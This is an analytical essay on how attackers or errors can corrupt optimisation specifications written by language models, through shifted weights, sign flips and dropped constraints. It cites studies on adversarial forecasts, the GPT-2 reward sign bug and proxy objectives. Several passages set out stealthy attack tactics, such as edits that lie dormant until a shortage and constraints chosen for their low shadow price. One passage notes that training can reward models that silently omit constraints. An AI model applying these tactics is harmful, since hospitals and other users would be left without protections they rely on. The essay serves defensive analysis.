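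An attacker can use the same calculation against the depot. Suppose that on the second day the attacker wants to move ten cylinders from hospital A to hospital B, changing the plan from (40, 20, 10) to (30, 30, 10). A cylinder saves 6 at A and 5 at B, so the attacker has to close a gap of 1. If the size of an edit is measured by its total change, raising A's delivery cost from 4 to 5 is enough. If it is measured by its largest single change, the attacker can split the edit into a rise of 0.5 for A and a cut of 0.5 for B. Either edit produces a tie, so the attacker would go slightly further to make sure of the result. A would lose a quarter of its supply, but the true cost would rise only from 550 to 560.

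Changing the weights cannot produce every plan. On the first day, no choice of weights makes a plan with 15 cylinders for C the only best one, because no plan with 15 is at a corner of the feasible region. Nor can any weights push C below 10, because they don't affect that region. Whole-number requirements make the inverse problem harder, but *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (2025) describes a method that solved instances on which an earlier one failed.

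To find the smallest edit, an attacker must know the specification or at least reconstruct it from the system's behaviour. In *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu (2026) consider an outsider who can query a system of this kind but sees only the resulting plans. For linear prediction models, they give conditions under which the outsider can recover the model up to a common positive factor, which doesn't affect the plan. Their attack concentrates its queries near the thresholds. As a defence, the system can return a slightly different plan when the weights are close to a threshold. They prove a limit on the regret this causes, which depends on how far the perturbation reaches. This is consistent with the bound above, since plans on either side of a nearby threshold have almost the same objective value.

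### Altered electricity prices

Kortmann and Cramer (2026) give the best measurements of what altered weights do to a realistic linear program. Their paper, *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, studies factories that shift their electricity use to cheap hours, a practice known as demand response. A neural network forecasts the next day's 24 hourly prices on the German market. An optimiser then schedules production to minimise the electricity bill at those prices, within limits on power, storage and how fast the factory can change its output.

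The attacker alters the network's inputs, such as the wind and solar forecasts, and the resulting wrong prices enter the objective as weights. An attack rate limits how much each input can change, and a rate of 1.0 allows a change of roughly one standard deviation. Kortmann and Cramer judged that a person might overlook changes at rates up to 0.1.

Kortmann and Cramer compared two attacks. An untargeted attack pushed the forecast as far as possible from the original. A "mirror" attack aimed for a price curve flipped around the day's average, so that expensive hours looked cheap. The untargeted attack caused forecasting errors two to three times as large, but it cost the factories much less because it mostly moved all the prices up or down together. They explain that scaling an objective leaves its best plan unchanged. A simpler reason applies in their basic model, where the plant must use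 a fixed total amount of power each day, so adding the same sum to every hourly price makes every schedule more expensive by the same amount.

They also modelled four industrial processes that use electricity to drive chemical reactions. The table gives results for the mirror attack over November 2024, in euros.

| Process | Savings from demand response without an attack | Extra cost at attack rate 0.1 | Extra cost at attack rate 0.5 |
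|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 81,000 | 2,900 | 60,400 |
| Chlorine and alkali | 9,000 | 600 | 8,000 |
| Aluminium | 305,000 | 16,800 | 401,500 |
| Hydrogen from water | 896,000 | 40,900 | 785,500 |

At a rate of 0.1, the attack removed between 4% and 7% of the savings. At 0.5 it removed most of them, and in the aluminium plant it turned them into a loss. This fivefold increase in the rate multiplied the extra cost by 13 to 24. The bound suggests that this happens because larger price errors also move the schedule across more thresholds, so both factors in $d^\top(x - y)$ grow together. The damage therefore shrinks quickly as the edit gets smaller.

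The hydrogen plant can also shut down completely, which makes its schedule a mixed-integer program, but the researchers found no sign that this made it more vulnerable. The season had a larger effect. In a separate simulation of a flexible plant, most of the savings disappeared in winter at the rate of 0.5, but some remained in summer, when solar power gives prices a strong daily pattern that was hard to invert with the attack.

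These results count against any general claim that optimisers turn small errors into disasters, but they may understate what a determined attacker could do. The mirror attack is a simple rule of thumb, and Kortmann and Cramer expect that better-designed attacks could cost more. The attacker also had to work through a forecasting model with a cap on every change, a limit that doesn't apply to someone who can edit a price list directly.

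### Attacks on predicted weights

Demand response is an example of a predict-then-optimise system, in which a statistical model supplies the weights and a solver uses them to choose a plan. Such systems are similar to the language-model pipeline. Their developers often train the prediction model to minimise regret instead of forecasting error, which is known as decision-focused learning. This is difficult because of the thresholds. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) explains that regret is flat almost everywhere and jumps at isolated points, which leaves the training algorithm with no slope to follow, so developers use smoother substitutes for regret.

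In *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, Farhat (2023) attacked ten decision-focused methods and a baseline trained only to forecast accurately. The tests covered three problems: finding the shortest path across a map from the computer game Warcraft, choosing a portfolio, and picking the most valuable items that fit within a capacity (the knapsack problem). The attacks changed the inputs by up to 0.15 to maximise either the forecasting error or the regret.

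The path and portfolio models resisted both attacks well, but the knapsack models did not. Their forecasts were far from the true values even when their decisions were nearly optimal. The models with the best decisions resisted the attack on forecasts but were the most vulnerable to the attack on decisions. Farhat hypothesises that a model that makes good decisions is robust if its forecasts are accurate and fragile if they are not. Geometrically, an inaccurate forecast can lie in the correct cone but close to a wall, or so far from the true weights that crossing a wall makes the decision much worse. This explanation fits the knapsack results, but Farhat did not measure the distances.

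Because benchmarks check only the final cost, an extracted specification with wrong weights can pass if the errors happen to cancel, and it could have very little margin for further error.

### Portfolios and batteries

Investors faced the problem of shifting weights decades before language models. In the standard mean-variance method, an optimiser chooses how much to invest in each asset, balancing expected return against variance, a measure of risk. The expected returns are estimates that enter the objective as weights. Variance is a quadratic term, so this is not a linear program. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Mean-Variance Portfolio Problems*, the best portfolio changes piecewise linearly with the estimated returns, so it moves continuously where a linear program's solution would jump. The damage bound still applies, because its derivation works for any objective to which the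 attacker adds a linear term.

*On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means* (Best and Grauer, 1991) reports that, when investors could not hold negative amounts of an asset, a surprisingly small increase in one asset's estimated return drove half the securities out of a portfolio. The portfolio's expected return and risk hardly changed. This matches the bound's prediction that a small edit can produce a very different plan worth almost the same. When the only constraint was the total budget, the return and risk could also be extremely sensitive. Without the ban on negative holdings, an optimiser can bet heavily against one asset to buy more of another, so the old and new portfolios can differ greatly.

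Practitioners still disagree about how much this matters. *Error Maximization*, a chapter of *A Practitioner's Guide to Asset Allocation*, accepts that optimisers put too much into assets whose returns look better than they are, but argues that the harm is usually modest because the assets that are easiest to confuse are similar to each other. Kritzman made much the same case in a 2006 article. Michaud (2019), whose earlier work popularised the phrase "error maximization", disagreed in a comment on that article. He took Kritzman's example of eight countries with nearly identical returns and simulated investors with only 60 months of data. At the middle of three levels of risk aversion, the best possible portfolio scored 3.3 on a scale of investor satisfaction, an equal split scored 3.0, and the optimised portfolios averaged 1.3. Michaud heads an investment firm and co-developed an alternative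 method, so he has a stake in the question, but his calculation is a fair challenge. However, 60 months of returns leave large errors in every estimate at once. The example shows that many large errors add up, but a single small error could still do little harm.

*Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control* (Li, Topcu and Chinchali, 2022) reports the largest effects, in a simulated battery. The attack alters the demand forecast that a controller uses to decide when to charge and discharge. Changes of total size 2, 7 and 20, spread over 120 hours of real demand data, raised the operating cost by 85%, 1,000% and 8,500% on average. Random changes of the same size did far less. Because the objective is quadratic and nothing limits the controller's actions, the plan moves in proportion to the error and the extra cost grows with the square of the error. Increasing the change tenfold, from 2 to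 20, therefore increased the extra cost a hundredfold. The effect is so strong because the battery's charge carries over from each hour to the next, so small errors in the same direction accumulate. The attack exploits this accumulation, and it depends only on how the battery and its cost function work, not on the actual demand.

### When the true objective leaves something out

The bound measures damage by the true objective, which may not capture everything the user cares about. When the edit takes ten cylinders from hospital C, half its oxygen, the true cost rises by only 2%. The objective adds a penalty of 10 for each missing cylinder, whether the shortage is spread over three hospitals or falls entirely on one. The planner's request that nobody be badly short appears only in the guaranteed minimums, so the 2% may understate the harm to hospital C.

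In *Can Linear Programs Have Adversarial Examples?*, Zečević, Dhami and Kersting (2021) built attacks around this gap. In their main example, a linear program assigns people to vaccination slots according to their health and priority. Wealth influences both in the synthetic data, but the program has no information about it. A slight change in the weights produced an assignment with almost the same score, and people in greater need still got their slots. But the new assignment clearly favoured the wealthy, which a comparison of the two scores would not have revealed.

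They also prove that such attacks exist when the weights come from data on individuals and a hidden factor influences that data. The theorem assumes that slightly different weights would produce a tie between several best plans, and that the attacker's change makes the solver return a different one. This means the true weights have to be close to a threshold. Large assignment problems with many similar people probably meet this condition often. The depot on its first day does not meet it for very small edits, because C has a full unit of margin.

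The second example from Zečević and colleagues is a model of a household's energy supply over a year. Lowering a price parameter for solar panels from 0.005 to 0.001 changes only one digit but cuts the price by 80%. This edit raised the best solar capacity from 1.76 to 7.15 kilowatts, cut grid electricity purchases by 42%, and lowered the reported total cost from 597 to 468. The researchers point to the extra risk of fires and workplace injuries, which the objective doesn't count, although they did not measure either.

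## A flipped sign: when the optimiser seeks the worst plan

Changing "minimise" to "maximise" in the oxygen problem makes the solver return the most expensive plan the constraints allow. On the depot's first day, with 90 cylinders in stock, that plan is (20, 15, 10). The solver reports a cost of 695 instead of 490. The plan leaves 45 cylinders in the depot while the hospitals are 45 short.

Maximising a formula gives the same plan as minimising its negative, so this edit amounts to a very large shift in the weights. If the true weights are $c$, the solver works with $-c$, and the change is

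$$d = (-c) - c = -2c.$$

An attacker can flip the objective's sign by adding one character, a minus sign in front of the formula. In the collected form of the objective, $900 - 6x_A - 5x_B - x_C$, the weights then go from (−6, −5, −1) to (6, 5, 1). The length of that change is about 15.7, while a change just over 1 can be enough to alter that day's plan.

Every reduced cost changes sign too, so each step away from the best corner now counts as an improvement. The solver returns the allowed plan with the highest true cost.

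The constraints limit the damage a full reversal can do. Every allowed plan on the first day costs between 490 and 695, so no edit to the objective alone can do more harm than reversing it. The damage bound for shifted weights doesn't help here, because for a full reversal it is always exactly twice the damage (410 against 205). The guaranteed minimums still give each hospital half of what it needs. If the specification lacked those minimums and required only that deliveries not be negative, the worst plan would deliver nothing, at a cost of 900. Without even that requirement, there would be no worst plan, and the solver would report the problem as unbounded.

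### Reversing the whole objective, one term or one inequality

A sign can also flip in a smaller part of the specification. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors that language models make in optimisation problems into 83 types, several of which are reversals. In one example, a power-purchasing plan maximises total cost, so the solver buys from the most expensive generators first. In another, a warehouse model optimises in the right direction but has a minus sign before its shortage penalty, so it rewards each shortage. In a third, a factory's maximum output becomes a minimum.

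The table applies such edits to the oxygen problem. The true cost is the plan's cost under the original objective.

| Edit | Plan with 90 cylinders | Reported cost | True cost | Plan with 70 cylinders | Reported cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (40, 30, 20) | 490 | 490 | (40, 20, 10) | 550 | 550 |
| Whole objective reversed | (20, 15, 10) | 695 | 695 | (20, 15, 10) | 695 | 695 |
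| Shortage charge reversed | (20, 15, 10) | −205 | 695 | (20, 15, 10) | −205 | 695 |
| C's delivery cost reversed | (40, 30, 20) | 130 | 490 | (35, 15, 20) | 235 | 595 |
| C's minimum reversed | (40, 30, 10) | 500 | 500 | (40, 30, 0) | 510 | 510 |

Reversing the shortage charge pays the depot 10 for every cylinder it fails to deliver. The solver therefore chooses to deliver as few cylinders as it can, which gives the same plan as a full reversal. The reported cost is negative because the imaginary income of 450 exceeds the delivery costs of 245.

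Reversing the sign of a single delivery cost has a smaller effect. On the first day the plan doesn't change, because hospital C already receives all it needs. On the second day C looks like the most profitable destination and gets its full 20 cylinders, which leaves fewer for A and B. Yet all 70 cylinders leave the depot, every hospital gets at least its minimum, and the total shortage is 20, just as in the correct plan. The true cost rises by 8%. Li and colleagues consider a reversed term often harder to detect than a missing one, because a reader who checks whether the term is present will find it.

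The reversed minimum turns "at least 10 cylinders for C" into "at most 10". On the second day C gets nothing, and the true cost falls from 550 to 510. The objective never contained the guarantee, so breaking it counts as a saving. The damage bound doesn't apply, since it assumes unchanged constraints. The edit also halves C's supply on the first day, when the original minimum was slack but the new upper limit is binding.

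Some reversed inequalities are easy to notice. If the stock limit becomes "at least 70 cylinders", the second day's plan is (40, 30, 20), which the depot cannot load. If the depot had 100 cylinders, the reversed limit would require it to deliver at least 100 to hospitals that accept at most 90, and the solver would report that no plan meets the constraints.

The objective can also be reversed in the code, after the formulation is written. Li and colleagues list a type of error in which the written formulation minimises and the solver code maximises, so a person who checks only the formulation finds nothing wrong. A minus sign in the code is weak evidence either way, because some solvers only minimise, and correct code for a maximisation problem must then negate every weight.

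Language models rarely get the objective wrong when nobody is attacking them. Experts examined 6,292 formulations and programs from 13 models for the OptArgus project and found errors in the objective in 92 of them, or 1.5%. They found constraint errors in 571 and faulty translation into code in 675. These totals include other mistakes as well as reversals, and the two larger groups include reversed inequalities and code with the wrong sense (minimising instead of maximising, or the reverse). The totals are also a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker chooses which error to aim for.

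### The GPT-2 sign bug of 2019

A well-known reversal happened by accident while OpenAI was training a language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes it in one paragraph. The training method didn't use a solver, but like a solver, it searches for whatever scores highest on a formula.

The team was adapting GPT-2, an early language model, to continue excerpts from books in a cheerful tone. People saw four continuations of an excerpt and picked the most positive and happy one. A second model learned to predict their choices and gave each continuation $y$ of an excerpt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The training then adjusted GPT-2 to maximise

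$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the continuation, $\rho$ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and $\beta$ is a weight. The second term, known as the KL penalty, penalises drift from the original model, which keeps the text fluent. A model that Ziegler and colleagues trained without it produced strings of repeated, disconnected words.

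One day a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. Normally that would have ruined the text, because reversing the whole formula gives

$$-R(x,y) = -r(x,y) + \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)},$$

which rewards text that the original model finds improbable. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The online author Writer, in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, suggests how this may have worked: the faulty code ran twice, once inside the penalty and once on the total, so the two flips cancelled for the penalty. OpenAI never published the exact details, but this reading fits the outcome. The formula that the training maximised would then have been

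$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}.$$

In effect, the bug reversed the score term and left the other intact, which is why the text stayed fluent. Under the intended formula, the best possible model gives each continuation a probability proportional to $\rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With the score reversed, this becomes $\rho(y|x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}$. Both contain the same factor $\rho$, so gibberish remains improbable, but the preference among fluent texts is reversed.

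The human raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit or offensive content as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive, which made such content the worst fluent text the model could write. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt. OpenAI's public announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

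The researchers were asleep during the run, so nobody stopped it, and they discovered the problem only after training had finished. They proposed a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which workers can pull to halt a production line, so that any rater could stop the training. This suggests that raters saw the output during the run but could not stop it. Their low ratings could not have corrected the model either, because the flipped sign turned low scores into high ones.

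The account is brief and includes no measurements, so it can't show how common such bugs are. But the same mechanism applies to optimiser pipelines. The intact penalty kept the text readable, much as intact constraints keep a plan orderly when one term of its objective has the wrong sign.

### A reversed penalty in drug design

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals deliberately reversed an objective. The company uses software to propose molecules as possible drugs, and the software normally penalised predicted toxicity. To prepare for an invited talk on misuse at an arms-control conference in Switzerland, staff made it reward toxicity instead. The software generated 40,000 highly toxic molecules within hours, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence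 could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), but the company made none of them.

The toxicity figures are predictions. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, argues that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such software, but not that the molecules were toxic, because nobody tested them. That seems right. The true number of highly toxic molecules may be lower than predicted, because a search for the highest predicted scores will also select some of the prediction's errors.

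The protection against toxicity was a penalty, so reversing its sign both removed the protection and made toxicity a target. The guaranteed minimums in the oxygen problem are constraints, so an attacker would have to edit them separately.

### When a reversal is easy to notice

The worst possible plan should be easy to notice. A participant in the forum discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* argues, about AI systems in general, that a system with a sign-flipped reward could end up in control only if the process had no checks at all. The GPT-2 bug partly supports this view, since the team noticed the problem once the run was over.

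In many simple optimisation problems, a reversed objective is easy to notice. A problem that minimises cost while meeting certain demands may have no upper limits on quantities, because the costs themselves discourage excess. If an attacker reverses its objective, the cost can rise without limit, and the solver reports that the problem is unbounded. If a factory maximises profit within its capacity and every product is profitable, the best plan under the reversed objective is to make nothing. The solver reports success, but few managers would accept an empty schedule. Reversing an objective with a quadratic cost, such as the variance in a portfolio problem, can also turn an easy problem into one that some solvers reject.

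Whether the solver reports an error can depend on how the language model wrote the problem. The oxygen specification calculates C's shortage as $20 - x_C$, which can never exceed 10. An equally valid version introduces a separate variable $s_C$ with $s_C \ge 20 - x_C$ and $s_C \ge 0$. Under the correct objective, the charge of 10 pushes $s_C$ down to the real shortage, and both versions give the same plan. Flipping the charge's sign lets $s_C$ grow without limit, so the solver reports an error because the problem is unbounded. With the original specification, the solver returns a plan labelled "optimal" after the same edit.

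Tight constraints make a reversal harder to see, though they also limit the harm. Suppose the depot has 50 cylinders. The correct plan is (25, 15, 10), at a cost of 665, and the reversed objective gives (20, 15, 10), at 695. Both plans look like the result of a severe shortage, and the five cylinders that the reversed plan leaves in the depot could be mistaken for a reserve. With 45 cylinders, only one plan meets the constraints, so a reversal changes nothing.

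Harm and visibility don't always fall together, though. In the power-purchasing example, the constraints require supply to match demand, so customers get their electricity whether the solver chooses the cheapest generators or the most expensive ones. Only the bill changes. The mirror attack that Kortmann and Cramer tested on factories has the same structure. Write $p_t$ for the price of electricity in hour $t$, $\bar p$ for the day's average price, $x_t$ for the power used and $X$ for the fixed daily total. Flipping the price curve around its average gives a cost of

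$$\sum_t (2\bar p - p_t)\,x_t = 2\bar p X - \sum_t p_t x_t.$$

The first part is constant, so minimising this cost is the same as maximising the real electricity bill. A perfect mirror attack would therefore completely reverse the objective, even though the word "minimise" would still be in the specification and the factory would still use its usual amount of power. Kortmann and Cramer's attacks only partly reversed the objective.

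A reversed sign may be hardest for a reviewer to spot when it affects only one term among many. In the oxygen example with C's delivery cost reversed, the second day's delivery list looks normal, and the only clue is a reported cost of 235 on a day that should cost 550. That gap is easy to see because the objective has so few terms. In an objective with hundreds of terms, one reversed cost might change the total by less than it normally varies from day to day. A separate record of whether the user asked to minimise or maximise would not help. In the tests of *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, that record catches every reversal of the whole objective. When only one term has the wrong sign, however, the choice to minimise or maximise still matches the record.

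## A dropped constraint: when a protection disappears unnoticed

If an attacker deletes the guaranteed minimums from the oxygen specification, the second day's plan for 70 cylinders changes from (40, 20, 10) to (40, 30, 0). Hospital C gets nothing, because the edited specification still rules out negative deliveries but allows zero. The reported cost falls from 550 to 510. The objective is intact, so anyone who recalculates the cost from the delivery list will also get 510.

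Removing a constraint can never make the reported value worse. Every plan that met the old constraints still meets the remaining ones, so the solver can always return the old best plan, and it returns a different one only if that plan scores at least as well. If $F$ is the original feasible region and $F'$ the larger one, then

$$\min_{x \in F'} c^\top x \;\le\; \min_{x \in F} c^\top x.$$

A flipped sign can raise the reported cost, and a sudden rise may attract attention. The full reversal, for example, raised the first day's cost from 490 to 695. A missing constraint instead produces a plan that looks at least as good as the correct one.

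### Shadow prices

The **shadow price** of a constraint is how much the best value changes for each unit of change in the constraint's limit. On the second day, raising C's minimum from 10 to 11 would move one cylinder from B, where it saves 5, to C, where it saves 1. The cost would rise by 4, so the shadow price of C's minimum is 4. Lowering the minimum from 10 to zero moves ten cylinders from C to B, so the edited plan saves 4 × 10 = 40. The stock limit has a shadow price of 5, because one more cylinder would go to B. The minimums for A and B have a shadow price of zero, because both hospitals already get more than their minimum.

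A constraint can hold with equality without affecting the plan. On the first day, the 90 cylinders in stock equal the total need, but the plan would be the same with 100 in stock.

Shadow prices change with the data and as a limit moves. With 60 cylinders the correct plan is (35, 15, 10), and a cylinder taken from C would go to A, so the shadow price of C's minimum is 5. Deleting that minimum frees ten cylinders but saves 45 rather than 50, because A is full after five more cylinders and the other five go to B. In a linear program, loosening a limit never saves more than the shadow price times the amount of loosening.

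This limits how much the reported cost can improve, but not how much harm the deletion can do. Suppose a delivery to C cost 5.1 instead of 9. A cylinder would then save 4.9 at C and 5 at B, and the shadow price of C's minimum on the second day would be 0.1. Deleting the minimum would still leave C with no oxygen, but the reported cost would change by only 1. An attacker who wants to avoid attention would therefore look for a constraint that protects something important and has a low shadow price.

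### An edit that waits for a shortage

Dropping the minimums has no effect on the first day. The table shows what it does at other stock levels.

| Cylinders in stock | Plan with minimums | Cost | Plan without minimums | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | (40, 30, 20) | 490 | (40, 30, 20) | 490 |
| 80 | (40, 30, 10) | 500 | (40, 30, 10) | 500 |
| 75 | (40, 25, 10) | 525 | (40, 30, 5) | 505 |
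| 70 | (40, 20, 10) | 550 | (40, 30, 0) | 510 |
| 60 | (35, 15, 10) | 605 | (40, 20, 0) | 560 |
| 50 | (25, 15, 10) | 665 | (40, 10, 0) | 610 |
| 40 | None possible | – | (40, 0, 0) | 660 |

With 80 cylinders or more, the edited specification and the original give identical plans at identical costs, so a team that tests the system on an ordinary day will find nothing wrong. The edit takes effect only below 80, when the hospitals need the guarantee. The attacker doesn't have to know when a shortage will happen, because the stock count triggers the change.

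The last row shows that the edit also hides a shortage. Forty cylinders are too few to meet all three minimums, so with the original specification the solver reports that no plan exists, and a person has to decide what to do. With the edited specification, it returns a plan marked "optimal" that sends everything to A.

A dormant edit matters only if it lasts until the shortage. In a system that repeats the extraction every morning, the attacker's text has to stay among the documents until then. But many organisations write a model once and reuse it. *ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as standard practice, with the model's structure in one file and new data for each run in another. If the language model leaves out the minimums when it writes the structure file, they will be missing from later runs too.

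The same thing happens without an attacker. Luo, He and colleagues call it "silent constraint omission" in *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (2026). Their example is a vehicle-routing problem, which needs a constraint against closed loops that never pass through the depot, since no vehicle could drive them. In their instance, the best routes contain no such loop anyway, so a program without the constraint gets the right cost and passes the usual check. They note that developers use this check to select training examples and to assign rewards during training. A model can therefore be rewarded for leaving out a constraint that happened not to affect the best cost.

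Wang and colleagues measured how much such verdicts depend on the data. They paired models written by four language models with correct reference models, gave each pair five random sets of data, and compared the best values. For more than 60% of the models, no plan met the constraints under the random data, so the comparison was impossible. Among the rest, 5.89% of pairs agreed on some data sets and disagreed on others. This figure covers every kind of modelling error, so it is not a rate for dropped constraints. It is also a poor guide to what an attacker could do, since an attacker could choose a constraint that binds only on unusual data.

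Missing constraints are common enough that a deliberate omission could pass for an ordinary mistake. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) reports that they make up 37.3% of errors on the NL4Opt word problems and 20.0% on Mamo ComplexLP, a set of harder linear programs. A constraint can also be lost when a correct formulation is turned into code. Li and colleagues describe an inventory model in which, as written, each period's stock equals the previous stock plus purchases minus demand. The code creates the variables but never adds the rule that links them, so the solver can use stock that was never purchased. As with a sense reversed in the code, the written formulation still looks correct.

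### Two edits together

Deleting a constraint also removes the limit it placed on damage from other edits. The next table shows the effects of combined edits on the first day, with 90 cylinders.

| Edit | Plan | Reported cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (40, 30, 20) | 490 | 490 |
| Minimums dropped | (40, 30, 20) | 490 | 490 |
| Shortage charge cut from 10 to 8 | (40, 30, 10) | 480 | 500 |
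| Both | (40, 30, 0) | 470 | 510 |
| Shortage charge cut from 10 to 1 | (20, 15, 10) | 290 | 695 |
| Minimums dropped and charge cut to 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 90 | 900 |

Dropping the minimums alone does no damage that day, and cutting the charge to 8 alone does damage of 10. Together they do damage of 20 and leave C without oxygen. The damage bound for shifted weights explains the difference. That bound is the change in the weights times the distance the plan moves. It still applies after the attacker removes the minimums, because they were slack and the correct plan is still the best one for the true weights. The weights change by 2 with or without the minimums, but without its minimum C can lose 20 cylinders instead of 10, which raises the bound from 20 to 40.

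The last row is worse. When the minimums are missing, a misplaced decimal point in the shortage charge does as much damage as reversing the whole objective. Nothing leaves the depot, and the solver reports a cost of 90.

A tester who tries each edit separately would underestimate their combined effect. The attacker could also make the edits at different times, starting with the dropped constraint, which has no observable effect until the second edit is made.

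### Constraints that remain in a weaker form

An attacker can also weaken a constraint instead of removing it. A reader who checks whether the specification mentions C's guarantee will still find it mentioned.

Changing "exactly" to "at most" can remove a protection without anyone noticing. An equality constraint sets both a lower and an upper limit, and this change deletes the lower one. Suppose a contract entitles C to exactly 10 cylinders. With 90 in stock, "at most 10" gives the same plan, because a delivery to C still saves 1 and nobody else needs the cylinders. With 70 in stock, C gets none. Changing "exactly" to "at least" would do no harm with 70 in stock, because sending C more than 10 would not improve the plan. The damage depends on which limit was constraining the plan.

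A hard rule can also become a penalty, such as a charge of $p$ for every cylinder by which C falls below 10. The solver then meets the guarantee only while $p$ is larger than the shadow price, which is the saving from each cylinder withheld from C. A penalty of 4.5 is enough on the second day, when the shadow price is 4. With 50 cylinders the shadow price is 5, so the solver accepts the penalty and sends C nothing. The plan becomes (35, 15, 0), at a reported cost of 660 instead of 665. A language model might make this change for an innocent reason, because penalties prevent the solver from reporting that no plan exists. But the guarantee is then only another weight, and an attacker can shift it or flip its sign.

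The third way is to change the limit itself. If C's minimum drops from 10 to 1, the second day's plan becomes (40, 29, 1) at a cost of 514. The saving is 36, which is the 9-unit reduction in the minimum multiplied by the shadow price of 4. The plan moves one cylinder for each unit of change in the limit, without the jumps that a shifted weight can cause.

A false stock count has a different effect. If the specification lists 80 cylinders when the depot has 70, the solver returns (40, 30, 10) at a cost of 500. The depot is ten cylinders short of that plan, so the last hospital the driver visits gets ten fewer than planned. If that is C, it gets nothing, even though the specification includes its guaranteed minimum and the plan meets it.

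### Small errors in the numbers inside constraints

The stock count was wrong by a seventh, but much smaller errors can make a plan unworkable when a constraint depends on a small difference between large numbers. Delage's *A short introduction to robust optimization* describes a drug company that buys raw material, extracts an active agent from it and sells the finished packs. The best plan uses every gram of the agent. If the material yields 2% less than the specification assumes, the company can make 2% fewer packs, but its profit falls by 22%, from $8,820 to $6,889. Under the plan, the company earns about $109,000 and spends about $100,000, so a small loss of revenue removes a large part of the profit.

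The best-known measurements come from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*. They took 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection of test problems for solvers. Many coefficients have values like −15.79081, which suggests physical measurements that nobody knows to seven digits. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski solved each problem as written, changed those coefficients slightly, and checked whether the solver's plan still met the constraints. They didn't change round numbers or the coefficients of equality constraints.

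Random errors of 0.01% in the coefficients were enough to break some constraint by more than 50% of its required value in 13 of the 90 problems. In one of them, PILOT4, the violation reached 210,000%. In most of the affected problems, errors ten times larger produced violations about ten times larger, because the plan stays fixed while the coefficients change.

For example, one constraint in PILOT4 requires a sum of many terms to be at least 23.4. In the solver's plan, one term contributes about 104,958 and the others subtract about 104,935, which leaves exactly the required amount. An error of 0.1% in the subtracted terms can add up to about 105, or 450% of 23.4. *Robust optimization*, a later survey (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002), gives the error as 0.01%, but the arithmetic only works for 0.1%. Expressing the violation as a percentage of 23.4 can exaggerate the practical harm, because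 23.4 is tiny compared with the terms in the sum.

An optimiser tends to produce plans that small errors can break. Leaving room in a constraint usually makes the objective worse, so the best plan runs some constraints right to their limits, and any error in the wrong direction violates them. Even so, most of the plans held up. Only 27 of the 90 problems appear in the table of bad cases that Delage reproduces, which covers errors of up to 1%.

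In these experiments, the researchers gave the solver the original coefficients and then tested its plan under changed ones. An attacker would instead change the coefficients the solver receives, while the real ones stay the same. In both cases, the plan is fitted to one set of coefficients and has to work under another. However, the experiments used random errors, and an attacker could choose the most damaging ones.

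**Robust optimisation** protects a plan against small errors in the data by requiring it to meet each constraint for every value of the data within a stated range. For the NETLIB problems, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found that protection against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%. This would defeat an attacker who changes only the fifth and later digits of a coefficient. Robust optimisation does not help against a deleted constraint, because it only strengthens constraints that are in the specification.

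### What happens to things the objective leaves out

Hospital C depends on its minimum because the objective gives it so little weight. If an objective omits something, only constraints can protect it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

They describe the world by $L$ attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility $U$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so every possible state $s$ satisfies $g(s) \le 0$. Because $g$ also rises with every attribute, more of one leaves less room for the rest. Each attribute $i$ has a floor $b_i$ below which it cannot fall. The optimiser receives a **proxy**, an objective that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.

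By their first theorem, if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy ignores ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could get a better score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy measures, so the state would not be final.

The second theorem states when this becomes disastrous. Take any level of utility $u$, however low, and consider the states that are possible and at least that good:

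$$\{s : g(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}.$$

Suppose this set is compact for every $u$, which here means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. Then if the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough, optimising the proxy ends with utility no higher than $u$. The proof uses the same exchange as before. Because the set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the optimiser can still lower the ignored attribute to raise one that counts. This gives a higher score, so the new state must lie outside the set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness the guarantee fails for some proxy. Diminishing returns and some technical conditions together ensure compactness.

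The floors correspond to the guaranteed minimums in the oxygen problem. Suppose the extracted objective omits hospital C, counting neither its shortage nor its delivery cost. With 70 cylinders, C's allocation falls to its floor, by the first theorem. That floor is 10 if the specification includes the minimum and 0 if it does not.

With 90 cylinders the theorem no longer applies. A and B can accept only 70 between them, so taking cylinders from C would not improve the score. All plans that fill A and B get the same score, so C might get anything from its floor to its full 20. The theorem assumes that freed resources always have another use, which is more likely in a shortage.

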